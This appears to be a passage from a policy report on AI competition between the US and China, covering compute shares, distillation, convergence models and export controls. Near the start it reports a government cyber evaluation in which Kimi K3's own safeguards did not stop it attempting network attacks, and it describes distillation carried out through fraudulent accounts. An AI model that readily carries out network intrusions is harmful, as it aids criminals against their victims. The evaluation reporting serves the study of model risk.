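| Attempts that completed the network attack | 1 of 10 | 6 or 7 of 10 |

K3 was still the best open-weight model on both tests. Its one success means it can break into a small, poorly defended network by itself, although the simulation had no defenders trying to stop it.

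The testers turned off the American models' outer safeguards. They did not need to do this with K3, because its own safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. Ordinary foreign customers get the American models with the outer safeguards on, so K3 may be more useful than the table suggests, both to security teams that attack their own networks to find weaknesses and to criminals.

Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models were on average four months behind the best closed ones in early 2026. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 465* that the British institute put the gap in cyber ability at four to seven months shortly before it tested K3, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. These are averages over many tasks, so a country that needs the best model for one task could be further behind.

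### Distillation

Chinese developers have kept the gap small partly through distillation. They send a strong model many questions, keep the good answers, and train their own models to produce similar ones.

This saves computing power because the stronger model has already learned how to solve the problems. A model that learns by trial and error has to generate many failed attempts for each success. In January 2025 DeepSeek compared the two methods on a model with 32 billion parameters from Alibaba's Qwen family. The version trained by large-scale trial and error solved 47% of the problems in a high-school mathematics competition, while the version trained on about 800,000 examples, most of them reasoning that R1 had written, solved 72.6%.

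If those examples averaged 5,000 tokens (an assumption), one pass through them would take:

6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (4 × 10⁹) ≈ 7.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP

Alibaba had already trained the underlying model on about 18 trillion tokens, which took about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than 4,000 times as much. So with distillation the last stage of training takes very little compute, but distillation can't replace the first stage. The developer still needs a good model to start with, either one that someone else has released or one it has the chips to train.

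The student model also learns only from the teacher model's outputs. American companies usually hide most of their models' reasoning, and their safeguards block many requests about hacking. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why K3 is so much weaker at exploiting software flaws than at other work. That is plausible, but nobody outside Moonshot knows how much of K3's training data came from other companies' models.

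American companies forbid competitors to use their models this way, and in 2026 they began to act together with the government. In February OpenAI complained to a congressional committee about DeepSeek. The same month Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and another Chinese company, MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its models. It said it was improving its detection of such accounts and sharing information with other companies. In April the White House adviser Michael Kratsios accused organizations, most of them Chinese, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale" and promised to help companies stop them.

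Price alone won't deter anyone. If each of the 16 million exchanges had produced 2,000 tokens at $15 per million, the total would have been about $480,000. Blocking accounts works better, and it has already helped delay Z.AI's GLM-5.5. If it keeps working, countries that rely on Chinese open-weight models will have a weaker fallback.

### What smaller states can do for themselves

In *Sovereign by necessity?*, Alan Woodward and Andrew Rogoyski of the University of Surrey conclude that training the best models is out of reach for countries that start with little AI capability. Four more modest kinds of independence are within reach:

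| Kind of independence | Rough cost | Does it depend on new open-weight models? |
|---|---|---|
| Running models on domestic chips | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars | Yes, to stay close to the frontier |
| Legal control over data and the power to audit AI systems | Modest | No |
| Adapting open models to national languages and needs | Under $10 million per model | Yes |
| Testing models and training people to run them | Tens of millions of dollars a year | Partly |

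The costs come from Woodward and Rogoyski, and the last column shows whether their conclusion would hold if companies stopped releasing open weights. They take this risk seriously. Beijing could restrict its companies' releases, for example if someone used a Chinese model to attack Chinese interests. In July, Washington was reportedly considering limits on access to Chinese open-weight models. Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and others published a defense of open models, while OpenAI and Anthropic were arguing the opposite in Washington.

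Companies may also have commercial reasons to stop releasing open weights. Meta, which did much to popularize the practice, kept its Muse Spark model closed in April 2026. According to *On Kimi K3*, by the blogger thezvi, Moonshot has told investors that it plans to sell shares in Hong Kong. New shareholders might ask why it gives away its most valuable product.

If releases stopped tomorrow, a country running K3 on its own chips could keep using it for years to summarize documents, sort security alerts and check code. But its model would fall another month behind every month, so a four-month gap would grow to 16 months after a year. The growing gap would matter little to a tax office but a great deal to a cyber-defense agency whose attackers have newer models.

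A middle-sized country might then train its own model. South Korea's state-backed program has produced one with 688 billion parameters, of which it uses 33 billion per token, according to the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026). At one byte per parameter, it would fit on a single server with eight H200s. But its developers based part of the design on research that Moonshot had published, so even a country that trains its own model benefits from other companies' openness.

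Woodward and Rogoyski recommend using at least two suppliers, preferably from different countries, and keeping an open-weight model on domestic chips as a backup. They say governments should regularly practice switching to the backup, and should negotiate for advance notice and published criteria before an ally cuts off a model, neither of which Anthropic's foreign customers had on 12 June.

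## What unequal computing power means for long-run competition

Chinese developers have stayed within months of the best American models with far fewer chips. Whether anyone can keep that up for decades depends on how much a model improves with extra computing power. Even if it improves very little, a country with more chips can run more copies of it.

### Who has the computing power in 2026

Epoch AI estimates from customs records and Chinese production figures that, since 2022, 72% of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips China makes itself. The American share of new compute rose to 78% in the first half of 2026, according to 商傳媒's *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成* (2026). China has about 18% of the world's AI chips by number, so its average chip is about half as fast as the average elsewhere.

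Earlier estimates gave China a 15% share, but they used a different dataset, which covered large clusters in May 2025. If the newer shares hold for the 17.1 million H100-equivalents that Stanford HAI counted, the United States has about 12.3 million and China about 1.7 million, a ratio of roughly seven to one. Dan Wang also puts the ratio at seven to one in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* (2026), while Parrack (2026) puts it at nine to one in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*

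These shares count chips by location, not by user. The chips that ByteDance rents in Johor count as Malaysian, and many of the chips in the United States serve customers abroad. Smuggling also makes China's total uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000, or about a third of China's total.

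### Why the models might converge

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) argue in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* that models trained on small budgets, which they call "meek", will end up about as good as models trained on large budgets.

The argument starts from loss, the standard measure of how badly a language model predicts the next token. Loss falls as training compute C (in FLOP) rises:

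L(C) = 1,070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

No amount of compute can bring the loss below 1.7, because nobody can predict every word of a text. Halving the rest of the loss takes nearly 90 times as much compute.

Now take two developers who each start with $1,000, enough for about 10²⁰ FLOP. One spends $1,000 on every later model. Its effective compute still grows 3.9-fold a year, because hardware gets 1.4 times better for the money and algorithms 2.8 times better. The other developer also raises its spending 3.6-fold a year, so its effective compute grows 14-fold. The formula then gives:

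| Years | Leader's advantage in compute | Loss on the fixed budget | Leader's loss | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 2.55 | 2.55 | 0 |
| 3 | 46 times | 2.15 | 1.95 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 340,000 times | 1.80 | 1.71 | 0.09 |
| 20 | 110 billion times | 1.71 | 1.70 | 0.01 |

The gap in model performance is widest after a little over three years and then narrows, although the leader's advantage in compute keeps growing. After ten years, the fixed-budget model's uncertainty about the next token is roughly equivalent to choosing among 6.1 equally likely tokens, compared with 5.6 for the leader's model. Nobody could realistically raise spending this fast for 20 years, but the leader would gain little even if it did.

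People who only run models catch up sooner. A user who can afford to run a model ten times as large benefits from about 100 times as much training compute, because a well-trained larger model has also learned from more text. Gundlach and colleagues assume that the cost of running a model of a given quality falls ninefold a year, so a user with a fixed budget can soon run the best model available.

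The evidence is mixed on whether other models are catching up with the best ones. On one widely used test, models that cost between $0.50 and $1 per million tokens had nearly caught up by 2025. But when Gundlach and colleagues compared models of a fixed size with the best models, the gap seemed steady or growing.

The formula also describes only how well a model imitates human text, which is measured by its loss. Developers now train models by trial and error on problems with checkable answers, and Gundlach and colleagues are unsure whether their argument covers this kind of training. Models with nearly the same loss can also differ greatly in ability. For example, very little internet text is arithmetic, so a model that can't add has almost the same loss as one that can.

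### Measures that converge and measures that don't

All three of them helped write a follow-up in July 2026, which is more a correction than a rebuttal. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, show that whether the gap closes depends on how one measures performance. They consider any measure that changes smoothly with compute and never falls as compute rises, and they prove two results about a leader whose effective compute grows faster than a follower's:

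- If the measure has an upper limit, the gap eventually shrinks to nothing, because both developers approach the same limit.
- If it has no upper limit, the gap shrinks to nothing only if the measure grows more slowly than log log C, the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. (This holds for measures that grow regularly, meaning that their slope against log log C eventually only rises or only falls.)

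The reason for log log C is that it turns a difference in growth rates into a fixed gap. Suppose the follower's effective compute grows a-fold a year and the leader's b-fold. After many years the logarithms of their compute are close to t × ln a and t × ln b, and the ratio between those is always ln b ÷ ln a. Taking the logarithm again turns that constant ratio into a constant difference. With the paper's growth rates of 3.8 and 11.4, the difference is:

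ln(ln 11.4 ÷ ln 3.8) ≈ ln 1.82 ≈ 0.60

Very few useful measures grow more slowly than log log C. A millionfold increase in C, from 10²⁰ to 10²⁶ FLOP, raises it only from 3.83 to 4.09.

Fogelson and colleagues illustrate both results with figures from METR, which measures AI agents' time horizons. An agent's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes with a 50% success rate. The time horizon has no upper limit, but the agent's success rate on one-hour tasks cannot exceed 100%.

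In their example, the leader's horizon reaches one hour in early 2025 and doubles every seven months. An agent succeeds 80% of the time on tasks a fifth as long as its horizon. The follower starts level with the leader in March 2023 and moves along the same path at 55% of the speed, since ln 3.8 ÷ ln 11.4 ≈ 0.55. Those assumptions give these results:

| March | Leader's horizon | Follower's horizon | Leader's success on one-hour tasks | Follower's success on one-hour tasks |
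|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 1.1 hours | 22 minutes | 51% | 29% |
| 2027 | 11 hours | 1.3 hours | 89% | 56% |
| 2031 | 1,325 hours | 18 hours | 99.8% | 92% |
| 2035 | 154,000 hours | 248 hours | 100% | 99% |

The gap in success on one-hour tasks falls from 33 percentage points in 2027 to one in 2035. Over the same years the gap in time horizon grows from 10 hours to more than 150,000, or about 75 years of full-time work. The agents are the same in both comparisons. (This is an illustration and not a forecast, as Fogelson and colleagues stress.)

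The same is true in chess. The strongest programs keep improving, and a bigger computer still helps one program beat another. But a program on a cheap phone already beats the human world champion, so the extra computing power is no use to someone who only wants to beat humans.

A company that wants an AI to run a two-year engineering project would still gain from more computing power. In some contests, only the ranking counts. For example, if a government gives a contract to the highest-scoring model, a developer that is always slightly behind never wins. Fogelson and colleagues say their results don't cover such cases.

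### A constant lead and a growing one

Both papers compare the leader with a follower whose budget never grows. That may describe a university, but China adds chips every year.

The computing power of the AI chips sold worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. If both countries' totals grow at that rate, the ratio stays at seven to one. If methods also become three times as efficient each year, the catch-up formula from the discussion of DeepSeek gives China a constant lag of about 12 months. The real delay is shorter, six to nine months by Wang's estimate, perhaps because Chinese developers can learn from American models' answers.

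More measures also converge when the compute ratio is constant. A measure then has to grow more slowly than log C, rather than log log C, because a sevenfold difference in compute is always the same difference in log C. Time horizon still doesn't converge. If it doubles every seven months, the longest tasks that a developer 12 months behind can handle are always less than a third as long as the leader's.

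If the ratio grows, so does the delay. In the METR example, the follower is 0.9 years behind after two years and 4.5 years behind after ten.

The evidence on whether America's lead is growing is thin. *Why America Wins*, by the AI Futures Project, a group that writes scenarios of rapid AI progress, put the ratio at five. It predicted that the gap would stay the same size, because Chinese companies were spending about a quarter as much on chips as American ones in 2025. The newer estimates of seven and nine suggest that the gap has widened, but they come from different methods. The Council on Foreign Relations expects Huawei's output to fall from 5% of Nvidia's in 2025 to 2% in 2027, which would widen the gap if China could get no other chips.

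Even if the leader's advantage rose from five to nine in a year or two, it would be growing much more slowly than in the two papers, where it about triples or more than triples every year. China should therefore stay closer to the leader than the follower in those papers does.

A single company's lead can't grow indefinitely. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* explains that OpenAI and Anthropic have added compute faster than the world as a whole by taking a larger share of the total. A company with a tenth of the world's chips can increase its share at most tenfold. After that, it can grow only as fast as the world's chip supply.

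### What more chips buy when models are equally good

RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted that Chinese models would match American ones that year. It argued that the United States would still keep a large advantage because it owns far more chips. The predicted date was too early, but the argument doesn't depend on it.

The simplest use of extra chips is to run more AI workers. Suppose, for illustration, that one AI worker needs the equivalent of one H100 full time and that each country uses half its chips this way. The United States would have about 6 million AI workers, China about 850,000, and a country with one supercomputer like Switzerland's Alps about 5,000. A more efficient model would raise all three numbers but leave the ratios unchanged.

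Researchers with more chips can also run more experiments. If testing an idea takes 100 chips for a week, a company with 70,000 research chips can test 700 ideas a week and one with 10,000 can test 100. If one idea in 50 works, the larger company finds 14 improvements a week and the smaller one finds two. In practice the advantage would be smaller, because researchers test the best ideas first and some companies publish what they find.

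In hacking, quantity can partly make up for quality. At Kimi K3's rate of one success in ten attempts at the simulated network attack, 22 attempts give a 90% chance of at least one success, if they are independent and nobody notices the failures:

1 − 0.9²² ≈ 0.90

The best American models succeed about 65% of the time, so they would need only two or three attempts. An attacker using K3 would need several times as many for the same result, and China has fewer chips to run them on. Real defenders would probably notice most of K3's 22 attempts.

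More chips also let a company serve more paying customers, whose money buys more chips. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Egan expects this kind of advantage to reinforce itself, because the country with the most compute can train, run and test more than any other.

A country's total computing power matters less if it is split among many companies. The AI Futures Project estimated that Google had about 15% of the world's advanced compute, OpenAI 5–10% and DeepSeek barely 1%. In its scenario, China puts two thirds of its compute into one national project. With China's current share of about 10%, that project would have nearly 7% of the world's total, within the range estimated for OpenAI. Chinese hospitals, factories and rival AI companies would have to share the remaining third of the country's compute.

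### If AI research automates itself soon

The AI Futures Project and Parrack, of the research group Forethought, both expect America's chips to matter more as AI takes over more of AI research. Today a company with seven times as many chips still needs human researchers to think of experiments. Once AI systems can do that, more chips would also mean more AI researchers, so progress would speed up most where there are the most chips.

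A small lead would be valuable if AI progress became much faster. At ten times the current pace, seven months would bring as much improvement as nearly six years do now, so a follower that stayed seven months behind would have a much weaker model than the leader.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate how close this is. They ask when AI progress would keep accelerating without any additional researchers or chips, and conclude that three numbers multiplied together must exceed 1. The first is the return on research effort, which they put at about 1. The next is how strongly a model's ability responds to better algorithms, about 6.5 on the scale they use. The last is how much one more point of ability, on an index that combines many tests, raises the productivity of AI research. It has to be at least 15%:

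1 × 6.5 × 0.15 ≈ 1

Since AI coding agents arrived, the actual figure has been around 9%, which gives a product of about 0.6. That is too low for progress to sustain its own acceleration, but the figure has been rising. It is also based partly on engineers' estimates of their own productivity, so it could be much too high or much too low.

Even if AI research speeds up, national power may grow more slowly. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, such as making training code faster, from the broad abilities that raise economic output. A computer can check within hours whether new code runs faster, but learning whether a new way of running a hospital works may take years. AI could therefore improve rapidly at AI research while the rest of the economy changes slowly. The speed-up could also stall if AI improves some parts of training but not others.

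China could also respond by pooling its chips, one of the objections Parrack considers. American companies would find this harder because they compete with one another.

### If progress takes decades

If powerful AI arrives slowly, today's chips will hardly matter. At a growth rate of 2.5-fold a year, all the AI chips now in the world will make up about 1% of the total in five years. Competition over decades depends on who can keep building chip factories, power plants and data centers.

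China has strong long-run advantages. It generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States, and Egan notes that it is putting close to $100 billion into chipmaking through a single state fund. Wang calls China an "engineering state" that builds quickly and the United States a "lawyerly society" with many ways to stop people from building. Phillips-Robins and colleagues see the American lead as fragile because of slow permits, a crowded electricity grid and local opposition. None of them predicts when China might catch up.

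Published forecasts don't even agree on the direction:

| Forecast | US share | China's share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 80% | – | Scott Bessent, US Treasury secretary |
| 2031 | About 69% | About 15% | Europe 2031 |

IANS's *US to have 80 per cent of global computing power by 2028* (2026) reports a forecast by Bessent that suits the US government, in which he serves. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* assumes that China's share will rise from about 11%, and calculates the American share by subtracting the shares of China, Europe and everyone else from the total. It measures China's current share by electrical power, which overstates that share because China's chips are less efficient.

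Based on the Europe 2031 figures, the United States would have 4.6 times as much compute as China in 2031. If the ratio fell from seven to 4.6 in five years and kept falling at the same percentage rate, the two countries would have equal compute around 2050.

That depends on Chinese factories solving the problems that now hold Huawei back, but 25 years is a long time in the chip industry. TSMC was founded in 1987 and led the world in manufacturing about three decades later.

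### If adoption and institutions matter more

A country can have excellent AI and get little from it. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives by Yotzov and colleagues, in which nine in ten said AI had not affected their company's productivity or employment in the past three years. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by an average of 1.4% over the next three years.

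At this stage, spreading AI widely may be worth more than improving it. Suppose one country's model raises output by 5% in every company that uses it, but those companies make up only a tenth of the economy. The country's total output rises by 0.5%. A second country has a weaker model that raises output by 4%, but the companies using it make up 40% of the economy. Its total output rises by 1.6%, more than three times as much.

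Chan (2026) told Congress in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* that Chinese policymakers mainly want to use AI as a tool. They are not aiming for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do almost any mental work a person can. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) describes the rivalry as a test of each country's system of government and economic model as well as its technology. China's cheap models and many AI engineers should help it in that rivalry, even with fewer chips.

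This view assumes that most valuable work resembles the one-hour tasks, where a good enough model does nearly as well as the best. It also assumes that a country can get enough chips to run its models. China's shortage could do more harm as more of its companies adopt AI, because each new user takes computing power from someone else. And adoption helps little in a contest where the better model wins outright, such as an attack on a well-defended network.

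Today's economic data support this future more than the other two, while the figures on AI research increasingly suggest automation. The three futures could also occur one after another. Slow adoption now is weak evidence about an economy in which AI systems can reorganize a company themselves.

### Countries with neither chips nor leading AI firms

Automated AI research would be the worst outcome for a country like Peru or Kenya. The best models would improve too quickly for open-weight copies to be a good substitute. If progress were ten times as fast, a four-month-old copy would be as far behind as a copy more than three years old is now. Such a country would need the leader's permission to use anything close to the best models, and would have little to offer in return. The Netherlands has ASML, South Korea has its memory makers, and the Gulf states have money and energy. They could bargain,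 but only while the leader needed those things.

Slow progress would give poorer countries more choice. Chinese suppliers might eventually have enough chips to export, and a government could use their offers to bargain with Nvidia and the American cloud companies. Egan worries about this because it would weaken American influence. Governments would also have less reason to hurry. A large cluster bought now will soon be a tiny part of the world's total computing power, so a government may do better to buy a small one and replace it regularly.

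If adoption matters most, these countries can do well without leading in any part of AI. Training nurses and tax officials to use a model built elsewhere would help more than a national supercomputer. The countries would still pay foreign companies for many of the models or chips, and they might need those companies' governments to keep allowing the service.

### What export controls are worth

Controls on chip sales to China are most valuable if AI soon automates AI research, since a few years' advantage could then decide who leads. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) describes this possibility as central to Washington's current debate about controls. CNAS (2026) adds that factories can't make chips fast enough to meet demand, so the United States has more reason to care where each one goes. Anthropic also wants tight controls and warns that in 2028 China could use American compute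 to catch up with or overtake the United States. It competes with Chinese developers, so it would also gain commercially from the controls.

A large lead in compute could also allow the United States to slow down. Parrack argues that it can "pace" its development of the most advanced AI for safety, because its real advantage is its chips rather than a few months of research. Parrack also considers the risk that export controls might fail in the meantime. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, thinks China would never accept a deal that left it permanently second, and proposes threatening to restrict trade unless both countries agree to slow down. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to disruptions in chip supply, which suggests that such a threat would put pressure on China, though China could retaliate by using its control of rare earths.

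Over decades, controls can probably only delay China. Fogelson and colleagues show that for any ability with an upper limit, a restricted country still reaches that limit, but later, as long as its hardware and methods keep improving. For abilities without a limit, controls could preserve a gap for much longer, but only if they also keep China from building its own advanced factories. Limits on chipmaking machines would then matter more than limits on chips, which go out of date within a few years.

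If long-run competition depends on how widely countries adopt AI, export controls would mostly reduce the number of Chinese companies and public services that can use AI at the same time. That does real harm to China, but American chipmakers also lose sales, and other governments see another reason not to depend on American suppliers.

Some dangers also depend on whether a model reaches a certain level of ability, such as being able to guide a novice through making a biological weapon, and small improvements beyond that add little to the danger. Fogelson and colleagues warn that developers with small budgets may eventually reach such levels too. Controls would then only delay these dangers, and their value would depend on whether governments used the time to fix vulnerable software and improve their defenses against disease.
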